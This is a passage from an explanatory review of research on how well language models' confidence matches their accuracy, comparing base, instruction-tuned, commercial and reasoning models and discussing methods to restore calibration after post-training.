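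In the survey, the five models in the table have an average calibration error of 0.022 with short answers and 0.030 with sentences, which vary more in wording. This small difference is consistent with the theory, which predicted that wording would matter little.

The comparison also partly checks the measurement. In mathematics, simple string processing extracts the short answers and a language model extracts the answers from sentences, so a fault in one method wouldn't explain good calibration in both styles. The check is weaker for TriviaQA and SimpleQA, where the same judge groups the answers in both styles and could make the same mistakes in each.

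A model can have similar calibration errors in both styles and still give different answers, because calibration compares each style's confidence only with that style's accuracy. For example, the model could be right on 30% of questions with an average confidence of 0.30 when it answers briefly, and right on 25% with an average confidence of 0.25 when it writes sentences.

### Small models are calibrated too

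Nakkiran and colleagues also checked whether scale affects calibration. Developers often don't disclose how much data and computing power they used, so the researchers used semantic accuracy as a stand-in. Among base models answering directly, they found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were generally well calibrated. The lack of correlation is partly because the errors were so small, since better models have little room to improve if nearly every model is close to the lowest score the method can give.

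The result differs from earlier findings on multiple-choice questions, including those of Kadavath and colleagues, whose larger models were better calibrated. The reason isn't obvious. When the answer is a single letter, the model's first-token probabilities are its answer distribution, so it doesn't have to predict that distribution in advance. According to the theory, calibration should therefore be easiest here for a model of any size. Perhaps small models handle the format badly because lists of lettered options are uncommon in ordinary text, which would leave more room for improvement on such questions after training. Solved examples in the prompt improved the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' models, which fits this explanation.

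Model size affects calibration less consistently in newer models, even on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger base model from each of three families on MMLU. It compared the probabilities of all four options with the answer key, using ten bins.

| Family | Smaller model | Error | Larger model | Error |
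|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.066 | 70B | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 0.043 | 30B | 0.040 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.062 | 27B | 0.103 |

The larger model was slightly better calibrated in two families and clearly worse in the third. The improvements are too small to mean much. All six accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report for these models are multiples of 1/285, which suggests they used 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have a measured calibration error of around 0.02. Their smallest model is five times the size of Kadavath and colleagues' smallest, so calibration could still improve with size among very small models.

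Plots of calibration error against accuracy can also mislead, because accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. If a model gives every answer with a confidence of 1 and is right on 90% of questions, its calibration error is 0.1, the most that overconfidence can produce at that accuracy. At 10% accuracy, the maximum is 0.9. Overconfident models may therefore seem better calibrated as they become more accurate, only because their maximum possible error falls. Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relationship between accuracy and calibration error, apart from this limit, among the overconfident configurations in the survey, most of which were instruct models.

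Conversely, a model that is right on 10% of questions can be underconfident by at most 0.1 on average. Good calibration on hard questions is therefore strong evidence against overconfidence but only weak evidence against underconfidence.

### Classifiers that train for too long

Such uniformly good calibration is unusual for neural networks. In 2017, Guo and others found severe overconfidence in image classifiers, though in 2021 Minderer and others found that some were well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to developers monitoring a classifier's errors instead of its loss.

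Suppose that, partway through training, a two-class classifier is right on 90% of new images with a confidence of 0.9, and its loss on them is 0.33. After more training, it is right on 91%, but its confidence has risen to 0.99 and its loss to 0.42. A developer who cares about the number of errors will keep the later version, even though it is badly overconfident. Developers of language models monitor the loss on new data, so they would keep the earlier one.

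This would explain why calibration varies between classifiers but hardly at all between the base models in the survey. If the explanation is right, a language model's semantic calibration should get worse when training continues well past the point where its loss on new text is lowest. Nakkiran and colleagues don't report a direct test of this, and the many other differences between classifiers and language models could also explain the contrast.

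### Evidence from other researchers

Nakkiran and colleagues list the small number of datasets as a limitation, although they don't expect the choice of dataset to matter much except in cases such as TruthfulQA. Other studies add only limited evidence. The 2025 study by Lamb and colleagues included pretrained models but was mainly about adjusting the temperature, and Wang and colleagues didn't test Sem-ECE on any base models.

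Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested base models on open-ended questions in *BaseCal*. On TriviaQA, they found that the base models in all three families they tested (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2) were better calibrated than their post-trained versions. This broadly agrees with the survey, and adds Olmo 2, which Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test.

However, it isn't a replication, because Tan and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. Suppose a model answers "The capital of France is Paris", giving "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and each of the five words before it 0.95. The average is 0.875, though the model may be unsure which city to name. There is no general reason for this average to match the share of correct answers.

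The method's results also varied greatly between datasets. In their main experiment, Tan and colleagues used base models to compute the average token probability of answers from the corresponding instruct models.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| WebQuestions | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Natural Questions | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| SQuAD | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

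These errors show that good calibration on TriviaQA may not carry over to other factual questions. They don't refute semantic calibration, since they concern a different kind of confidence in answers that another model wrote. TriviaQA is one of only two factual datasets in the survey, so it would be useful to measure the semantic confidence of base models on the other three datasets in the table.

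The survey also gives no direct evidence about other languages or ambiguous questions, because its datasets are all in English and are meant to contain questions with one right answer. The theory suggests that a model should be calibrated in any language that makes up a reasonable share of its pretraining text, but it gives less reason to expect this for rarer languages.

### When several answers are right

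Agreement among samples is a poor guide to correctness when a question has more than one right answer, as many ordinary questions do. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions that each have one, two, four or six right answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds right answers without otherwise changing the question.

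Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was right on 48% of the questions with one right answer, and its confidence, measured by agreement among its responses, averaged 51%. On questions with six right answers, its accuracy rose to 62% but its confidence fell to 36%, so it went from slightly overconfident to underconfident by 26 percentage points. Its confidence fell by about 15 points, compared with only 6 for the 8B version. The researchers suggest that larger models know more of the right answers and therefore divide their responses among more of them.

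MACE's results cover only instruct and deployed models, but base models should have the same difficulty with questions that have several correct answers, because it comes from measuring confidence by agreement. Suppose a model is asked 20 times to name a drug for a headache, and it answers ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen six times and something wrong twice. Its semantic confidence is 0.6, the share of its most common answer. If a grader accepts any suitable drug, that answer is correct, so a model tested on many such questions will look underconfident.

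Nakkiran and colleagues' definition instead compares the model's top answer with a single reference answer, which the theory treats as a random draw from what people write. If writers name ibuprofen 60% of the time, a confidence of 0.6 in ibuprofen is perfectly calibrated. So semantic calibration, strictly speaking, is about the chance that a model's answer matches the reference. This equals the chance that the answer is right only if the question has one right answer and the reference gives it.

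One remedy is to add up the confidence of several likely answers, and MACE proposes a method of this kind. It evaluates the method by AUROC, which can't show whether such sums are calibrated. Confidence calibration doesn't guarantee that the sums are calibrated.

### Long text

A story or an encyclopedia article has no single answer to extract, so semantic calibration doesn't apply to it directly. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied a different property, which Braverman and others had introduced in 2020. A model is entropy calibrated if

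H = L

Here p is the model's probability for a text, H is the average of −log p over text the model generates, and L is the same average over text people wrote. L is the model's ordinary loss. H is the entropy of the model's strings, whereas semantic entropy is computed after grouping strings by meaning. If a model's loss on human text is 2.5 nats per token, its own text should also average 2.5 nats per token. Text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent, and text with too little tends to be repetitive.

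Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers used 5,000 examples of each kind.

The models were not entropy calibrated. Their loss on human text stayed about the same or fell slightly over a passage. The entropy per token of the text they generated was higher than this loss, and the gap grew as the text got longer.

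The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. During training, a model always continues text that a person wrote, but when it generates text, it continues its own. If it produces an odd word, the next prediction starts from a context unlike those in its training text, which makes further odd words more likely. Braverman and others proved that in the worst case, the gap grows roughly with the square root of the token's position, so it could be ten times as large at the thousandth token as at the tenth.

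Larger models did little better on ordinary text. For the newer families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, the gap was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.13. At that rate, going from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters only halves it. For the older families, the gap hardly shrank. It shrank faster on code, with an exponent of about −0.35 in the newer families, which would reduce it to about a sixth over the same range.

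Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of rare words. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common word is proportional to 1/i^α, and that a generator goes off track whenever it produces a word that it saw only once in training. With m words of training text, the chance of this at each step is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

In the Wikipedia passages and stories, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps. In code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The predictions are close to the measured values, but Cao and colleagues say the relationship needs more testing because there were only three datasets, two of them similar.

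### Why short answers can be calibrated when long text isn't

The two results are compatible partly because short answers end before much error can accumulate. Entropy calibration also includes uncertainty about every word, whereas semantic confidence excludes differences in wording that don't affect the answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning is an intermediate case, since it ends in a single answer but may take hundreds of tokens to reach it.

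The theory of tilts suggests a deeper reason. Suppose we raise the probability of every possible text to the power 1 + ε and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. This is an exponential tilt with w(z) = ε log p(z), and the slope of the loss at ε = 0 is L − H, where L is the model's loss and H is its entropy. If the entropy is higher than the loss, the slope is negative, so a small positive ε would lower the loss. The base models that Cao and colleagues tested could therefore have been improved in this way.

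However, that improvement may be hard to learn. To make this change one token at a time, a model would have to estimate how each possible next token would affect its uncertainty about the rest of the text. Tilting a short answer requires only the probability that the answer will end up in the top class. A much simpler change is to lower the ordinary temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately, but Cao and colleagues found that this reduced the entropy and raised the loss. So only the harder change could have lowered the loss, as we would expect if pretraining finds only the improvements that are easy to learn.

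This account assumes that future uncertainty is hard to predict, but Cao and colleagues suspect that it isn't especially hard for a neural network. They prove that accurate predictions of future entropy would make it possible to calibrate a model's entropy without raising its loss. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every possible next token, and they leave open how accurate such predictors could be. If a small LoRA adapter could easily learn to make these predictions, pretraining would have left an easy improvement unused. That would cast doubt on the assumption Nakkiran and colleagues use to explain semantic calibration.

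## Comparisons of pretrained models with instruction-tuned and deployed models

Most people who ask language models questions use instruction-tuned models, so the calibration of base models helps them only if it survives further training. Comparing the two also tests the theory, which predicts calibration from cross-entropy training but gives no reason to expect it after training on preferences or rewards.

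### One model at three stages of training

The cleanest comparison follows a single model through stages of training. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 and two models from the Zephyr project derived from it. One was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses by minimizing cross-entropy loss. The other was trained with SFT and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses with one marked as better.

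On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base model had a calibration error of 0.022 with short answers and 0.012 with full sentences. The SFT model was better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this order because only DPO uses a loss other than cross-entropy.

Both Zephyr models received their prompts in a chat format with instructions on how to answer, while the base model received plain text. The format therefore can't explain why the DPO model did worse than the SFT model, though it could explain some of the difference between the SFT model and the base model.

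The DPO loss for a pair in which response A is marked as better than response B is

−log σ( β [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before DPO, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. A smaller value of the constant β lets the model move further from p₀. The loss depends on the probabilities p gives the two responses only through their ratio, so halving both leaves it unchanged. *CATTO* (2026) attributes the drift in confidence to this feature of preference training and proposes a remedy.

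Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and on questions of this kind each is correct that often. If raters always prefer the correct answer, the first answer wins 60% of the comparisons. The average loss is then lowest when σ returns 0.6, which requires the expression in square brackets to equal 0.405/β, or about 4.05 when β is 0.1, a common choice. The ratio between the two probabilities therefore has to grow by a factor of e^4.05, or about 58, from 1.5 to about 86. This raises the model's confidence in the first answer from 60% to 99%, though the answer is still right only 60% of the time. Even with β at 1, the confidence would rise to 69%.

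The model in this example has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. It becomes overconfident because DPO turns a modest preference into a large change in how often the model gives each answer.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues, in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B was significantly overconfident after DPO. They attribute this to "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates its probability on the preferred answer and leaves little for alternatives that might be correct. Their evidence supports this explanation, but it comes from multiple-choice questions and so doesn't directly measure semantic calibration. Problems can also arise earlier in preference training, in the reward models that score responses in place of human raters during reinforcement learning. Leng and others found in 2025 that these models often give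 higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

The Zephyr comparison covers only one family of seven-billion-parameter models, so it doesn't establish that SFT is harmless to calibration. Cross-entropy loss favours calibration on text like the training text, and a set of example conversations is far smaller and narrower than a pretraining collection. A model that learns to imitate confident answers to questions it can't answer may sound equally confident on other questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Zhu and others identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration.

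The two published abstracts give different causes for the loss of calibration. The 2025 preprint says that "RL instruction-tuning" breaks calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues keep this wording on Apple's website. Their conference abstract attributes the loss to "instruction-tuning procedures", which would include SFT, but mentions no result that implicates SFT. The preprint's wording fits the Zephyr comparison better, though not perfectly, because DPO isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The model doesn't generate responses and earn rewards during DPO training, although the inventors of DPO derived it from a reinforcement learning objective. "Preference and reward training" would describe the evidence more accurately than either phrase.

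### Instruct models that answer directly

The survey by Nakkiran and colleagues included more than 30 instruct models, most of them derived from its base models. When they answered without reasoning, many were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The table gives SmoothECE scores on OpenMathInstruct-2 for the instruct versions of five models whose base versions all scored below 0.05.

| Instruct model | Short answer | Full sentence |
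|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.941 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.947 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.951 | 0.504 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.262 | 0.056 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.527 | 0.209 |

The Qwen3 scores for short answers are close to the worst possible. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its share of wrong answers, so an error of 0.94 means that the model's top answer was right on at most 6% of the questions, even though nearly all 50 samples agreed on it.

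Accuracy that low may reflect a problem with the format as well as with confidence. Qwen3's instruct models normally begin a reply with a marker that opens their reasoning. If the string processing extracted that marker as the answer, 50 identical markers would count as complete confidence in a wrong answer. The filter for overlong replies might not catch this, because it checks only the number of characters before the first line break. This explanation is a guess, but the possibility makes the Mistral and Mixtral results safer evidence of how post-training affects confidence.

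Those results vary a good deal. With short answers, Mistral Small's error was ten times as high after post-training as before. With full sentences, it rose only from 0.037 to 0.056, a difference barely noticeable on a reliability diagram. Ministral 8B Instruct had an error of 0.020 or less in two of the survey's three answer styles. Only chain-of-thought involves reasoning first, so at least one of those two styles must be direct. An instruct model can therefore be as well calibrated as a typical base model even when it answers directly. The conference abstract's phrase "systematically break" is too strong for the survey's own results, unless it means only that the damage is common.

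The theory doesn't predict which instruct models will be the exceptions. Most developers combine SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, and they rarely publish enough detail to trace a difference in calibration to a particular step. Perhaps Ministral's developers used less preference training, or a form of it that changed the answer probabilities less, but we can't determine this from the survey.

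### Five commercial models

Wang and colleagues tested their sampling framework, Sem-ECE, on five commercial models, all available in early 2026. The table gives each model's accuracy and its calibration error, computed from 50 answers per question with the same-sample estimator. The Grok 4.20 version tested doesn't reason before answering.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA error | Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam error | PopQA accuracy | PopQA error |
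|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.20 | 10% | 0.47 | 40% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.46 | 51% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.18 | 15% | 0.54 | 51% | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.36 | 7% | 0.60 | 41% | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.52 | 5% | 0.69 | 39% | 0.48 |

All 15 calibration errors are far larger than the few hundredths typical of base models. SimpleQA allows the most direct comparison, because the base models in the earlier survey also answered its questions and were nearly all well calibrated. The two studies used different prompts and measures of calibration error, but these differences are unlikely to produce gaps of 0.18 to 0.52.

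On SimpleQA, an average of about 42 of Claude Opus 4.6's 50 answers to a question agreed, for a mean confidence of 0.835, but its accuracy was only 48%. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy, 0.353, is almost exactly the model's calibration error. Calibration error counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, which would partly cancel in the averages, so the match implies that agreement overstated the chance of being right at practically every level of confidence, whether most of the answers agreed or only half did.

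More accurate models weren't reliably better calibrated. GPT-5.4 was right less often than Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA but had a much smaller calibration error. The contrast is larger when each error is expressed as a share of the maximum possible at that model's accuracy, which was 68% for Claude and 30% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's answers evidently varied more than Claude's on questions it couldn't answer correctly.

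The calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam are larger partly because accuracy was so low, which leaves more room for overconfidence. Its creators also selected questions that leading models of the time had failed to answer, which can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. For example, if a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70 right, discarding half of the questions it got right and none of the others leaves 35 right and 30 wrong answers. Accuracy falls to 54% while confidence stays at 0.7. Selection also affects newer models, though less strongly, because they tend to share some of the older models' mistakes. SimpleQA's creators also chose questions that were hard for earlier models, but base models were well calibrated on it anyway, so selection probably isn't the main reason for the errors there.

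Wang and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage and averaged the figure over the 50 answers. Agreement had a lower calibration error than stated confidence for 11 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, or 12 with the held-out estimator. Three of the four exceptions involved Claude Opus 4.6, whose stated confidence on SimpleQA had an error of 0.20, against 0.35 for agreement. The comparison slightly favours agreement, because the researchers recorded a confidence of 100% whenever they couldn't find a percentage in the reply.

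The results have other limits. GPT-5.4 grouped the answers for every model, including its own, so any quirks in its judgments affect all the scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Most importantly, the scores show that widely used models were overconfident, but they can't show how much of that overconfidence came from post-training, because the companies don't offer the base versions for testing.

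### Longer answers to scientific questions

The commercial results suggest that agreement among an instruct model's answers is a poor guide to accuracy, but a large benchmark of scientific questions seems to show the opposite. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 openly available models on seven datasets. The questions ranged from simple arithmetic to GPQA, graduate-level science questions whose answers are meant to be hard to look up. The average response was 286 tokens long on the easiest arithmetic set and 2,403 on GPQA.

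In their first experiment, Müller and colleagues measured the probabilities that base, instruct and reasoning models gave to the lettered options in multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in most families, with Mistral again an exception. Many instruct models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, which the paper calls polarization. It distinguishes this from ordinary overconfidence, which can often be corrected afterwards. For example, if a model gives 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time and 70% to answers that are right 50% of the time, one can lower both figures. But when a model gives 99% to every answer, its confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

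Polarization can also be hard to detect on easy tests, where a model that assigns 99% confidence to every answer has a low calibration error because nearly all its answers are correct.

Among models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were as polarized as ordinary instruct models, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probability more widely and were sometimes better calibrated than base models. Müller and colleagues hypothesize that the developers' training methods explain the difference, because the models divided by developer rather than by size or design. They had no access to those methods to test this.

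The second experiment used long answers. Each model wrote ten responses per prompt, on 250 questions from each dataset, and the researchers compared four sources of confidence:

| Source of confidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | Mostly a few high values, unrelated to accuracy in instruct models |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its own answer | Mostly close to 1 |
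| Product of token-level confidences | Close to 0 for nearly every long response |
| Agreement among the ten responses | Closely related to accuracy across models and datasets |

The third method fails largely because it multiplies the confidences of all the tokens, so the score shrinks as a response gets longer. At a confidence of 0.99 per token, a 286-token response scores about 0.06, and a 2,403-token response scores about 3 in 100 billion.

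Agreement was clearly the best of the four. It is less certain that it was as well calibrated as the paper's title suggests, partly because of how the researchers handled multiple-choice questions. They had the model judge each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, to encourage open-ended reasoning. Confidence was the share of responses that gave the same verdict on that option.

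This format understates overconfidence. A model that confidently chooses a wrong option gets two verdicts wrong, by accepting that option and rejecting the right one, but it also correctly rejects the other two, so its accuracy on the question is 50% instead of 0. A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, and chooses the right option on 60% of questions, would be overconfident by 0.4 in an ordinary test but only by 0.2 in this one. The arithmetic datasets avoid this problem because the researchers grouped those responses by their final number.

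The paper's main summary of the second experiment is also a correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. Like AUROC, a correlation can be perfect when calibration is poor, for instance if accuracy is exactly half of confidence in every bin. The researchers also publish calibration errors and calibration plots, which they describe as well aligned, so their conclusion isn't based only on the correlation.

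Müller and colleagues present their result as an extension of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues to harder problems. The problems are harder, but the models are also of a different kind. Müller and colleagues left base models out of their second experiment because those models understood the long tasks too poorly, so the benchmark doesn't show whether post-training improved or damaged the calibration of long answers. It adds to the evidence that post-trained models can be fairly well calibrated on some tasks, which is consistent with the theory but not explained by it.

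The conflict with the commercial results may arise from the kind of question asked. Most questions in SimpleQA and PopQA test facts, while much of the science benchmark tests calculation. A model that makes a slip in a long calculation will often make a different one the next time, so its wrong answers vary and its confidence falls. If a model has learned a wrong fact, it can repeat that fact in every sample and its confidence stays high. This explanation fits the results, but neither study tests it directly.

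### Chat format and ownership of an answer

Instruct models usually receive questions in a chat template, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's. Base models don't, so a difference between the two kinds of model may come from the training, the format, or both. To separate these effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six instruct models the same MMLU questions with and without the template. They measured the probabilities of the lettered options, not agreement among sampled answers.

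| Average over six models | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.062 |
| Instruct model without chat template | 72% | 0.193 |
| Instruct model with chat template | 73% | 0.220 |

The template accounts for only about a sixth of the total increase in average error. The increase varied widely between model families. With both changes, error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

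The researchers then asked the models directly how confident they were in each option, using three methods: a percentage, a phrase such as "somewhat high", and the probability of the token for "True". Instruct models had higher calibration errors than their base versions with every method, but the base models also did poorly, with an average error of 0.39 when asked for a percentage. So a base model with well-calibrated answer probabilities may still be unable to report its confidence in words.

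A further experiment tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. The researchers put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked for the model's confidence. All six models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "True", 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. The answers included both right and wrong options, so the models were not just recognising their own good answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias, and recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be correct.

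This bias can't directly explain overconfidence in semantic calibration. When researchers sample 50 answers, the model generates each one without the others in its context and doesn't evaluate them. Ownership could matter only within a single response, for instance if a model states an answer early and then argues for it. The template could still affect sampled answers, since it changes the context for generating them. The template's small effect on letter probabilities suggests that it isn't the main cause of the overconfidence, but a direct test would require sampling open-ended answers with and without it.

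### Restoring calibration after post-training

If post-training damages calibration by changing how a model divides probability among its answers, developers might repair it most simply by adjusting the temperature afterwards, as Lamb and colleagues did using labelled questions. This works poorly when a model is polarized, because a single temperature can't recover distinctions the model no longer makes.

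Xiao and colleagues instead continue training after DPO and add a penalty for calibration error to the loss. They argue that as fine-tuning pushes a model toward higher performance, the model eventually enters a "non-calibratable" regime, where ordinary fine-tuning can't keep the error low and the penalty becomes necessary. Their calibration plots for Llama 3.1 8B show an improvement on multiple-choice questions. To get calibrated open-ended answers, developers would need to apply the penalty to semantic classes.

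Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merge a model's parameters from before and after alignment, which requires no further training. Some of the resulting intermediate models were more accurate than either original and recovered much of the lost calibration. This suggests that a model can keep post-training's gains in accuracy without all of the overconfidence that comes with them.

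Another approach changes the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and rewards the model only if the answer is correct. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that this reward doesn't depend on confidence, so a confident mistake is treated the same as a hesitant one. Other researchers have responded by training models to state a confidence along with each answer. As their title indicates, Yu and colleagues use a reward at the level of meaning.

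A simple example shows how a reward on meanings can favour calibration. Suppose a model samples many answers to each question and receives

R = 2 × (share of correct answers) − (chance that two sampled answers agree)

In the earlier example, two answers are right 60% and 40% of the time on questions of a certain kind. A model that always gives the first answer has an average R of 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 0.2. A model that gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time is right 52% of the time, and two of its answers agree 52% of the time, so its average R is 0.52. No other proportions give a higher average R. The second term penalizes agreement that accuracy doesn't justify, much as cross-entropy loss does. R is a version of the Brier score, a standard proper scoring rule, applied to semantic classes.

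The example also shows why developers may hesitate to use such a reward. The calibrated model's single answers are right less often than the overconfident model's. Choosing the most common answer from many samples makes up the difference, but it requires much more computation.

All of these repairs except merging need correct answers to learn from. A model could instead learn at test time from the frequencies of its own answers, for example by treating its most common answer as correct and rewarding agreement with it. This assumes that the most common answer is usually right. Even when that assumption holds, the method works against calibration, because it raises the model's confidence in that answer without making the answer right more often.

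A gentler method would leave the answers alone and train the model to state a confidence equal to how often it gives each answer. This depends on those frequencies already being calibrated. On SimpleQA, it would have taught Claude Opus 4.6 to state an average confidence of about 84% for answers that were right 48% of the time. For this reason, a base model is a more promising source of confidence estimates than the instruct model. Tan and colleagues use a base model's token probabilities to score an instruct model's answers, and Luo and others (2025) use a pretrained model to guide the calibration of a post-trained one. Both methods require a suitable base model, which the companies behind most commercial models don't provide.

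## Reasoning before answering, and whether a model can foresee its answer

A base model is a good source of confidence estimates only if it stays calibrated in the ways people want to use it. The well-calibrated base models in the survey answered immediately, but models usually solve far more math problems when they reason first. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason before answering, most of the good calibration disappeared.

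### Right answers with too little agreement

The survey used chain-of-thought prompts only for GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. Each solved problem in these prompts has a few lines of working followed by "My answer is:" and the result. Answers are grouped only by their result, so two chains that reach 10 by different routes fall in the same class.

Base models were underconfident on both GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Instruct models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The table gives SmoothECE scores on OpenMathInstruct-2 for the same five models as before, now with reasoning.

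| Model | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.230 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.202 | 0.154 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.086 | 0.090 |

When the base versions reason before answering, their average calibration error is 0.17, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 when they answer directly. For Qwen3, the instruct versions were better calibrated than the base versions, so post-training doesn't always make calibration worse when a model reasons first.

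A base model can be underconfident on GSM8K. Suppose, for illustration, that on nearly every question 60% of a model's chains reach the correct answer, while the other 40% contain errors and end in various wrong numbers. The correct answer wins the vote on nearly every question, so accuracy is close to 100%, but confidence is only 60%, which gives a calibration error of about 0.4. Even if all the faulty chains agreed on one wrong number, that number would win only about 8% of the time with 50 samples. Nakkiran and colleagues describe the same pattern in their results, where the most common answer is almost always right but has a weak plurality.

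In this example, any single chain also has a 60% chance of being right, so the figure is accurate for someone who asks the model once. It is wrong only as an estimate of how often the answer that wins the vote is right. The calibration error of 0.4 equals the gain in accuracy from voting instead of taking a single answer, which is why self-consistency works so well on such problems.

Nakkiran and colleagues don't explain why instruct models err in different directions on the two datasets. Part of the reason may be that strong models have near 100% accuracy on GSM8K, which leaves almost no room for overconfidence. Post-training that concentrates a model's answers would raise its confidence on both datasets. This would bring confidence closer to accuracy on easy problems, but could push it too high on hard ones.

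Among the underconfident configurations, more accurate models were not generally better calibrated, although calibration error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues are unsure whether that exception is robust. High accuracy doesn't mathematically guarantee low calibration error, since the correct answer could win every vote with a share of only 40%.

### Why pretraining would leave the error in place

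Underconfidence this large adds substantially to the pretraining loss. Because the reference solutions end in the correct answer, a model whose top answer is nearly always right would lower its loss by about ln(0.99/0.6), or 0.50 nats per question, if it raised its confidence from 0.6 to 0.99. For the overconfident model used to introduce the theory, with a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6, correcting the confidence would lower the loss by only 0.023 nats. If pretraining removes even small faults that are easy to correct, this much larger one must be hard to correct.

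Nakkiran and colleagues propose that calibration is hard when a model reasons before answering because the model can't foresee its answer. To tilt its next-token probabilities towards calibration, it would have to estimate, before doing the working, how strongly its answers will agree and where each possible next token would lead. The researchers added this explanation to the abstract of their conference version. They also point out that reasoning helps because it lets a model use more computation than an immediate answer allows, and that this also undermines the conditions for calibration.

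This account explains why calibration might fail but not why base models err toward underconfidence. Work on entropy calibration suggests a possible reason. The base models that Cao and colleagues tested generated text with more entropy than their loss on human text, and the excess grew with length. If the same happens in written reasoning, a long chain will contain more errors than it should, and the final answers will agree less, often without a change in the most common answer. Nobody has tested this link, but if it is right, the length of the reasoning may cause some of the miscalibration that the theory attributes to a lack of foresight.

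### An adapter that has to skip the reasoning

To test their explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to predict a base model's own answers. LoRA adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each of the network's weight matrices. They used rank 8, so for a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, the thin matrices are 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, and training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. An adapter this small can probably bring out what a model already represents, but it has little capacity to learn a new skill such as doing five steps of arithmetic at once.

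The researchers tested Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on GSM8K. Each model answered in three styles (short answers, full sentences and chain-of-thought), which gives 15 configurations, each with its own adapter.

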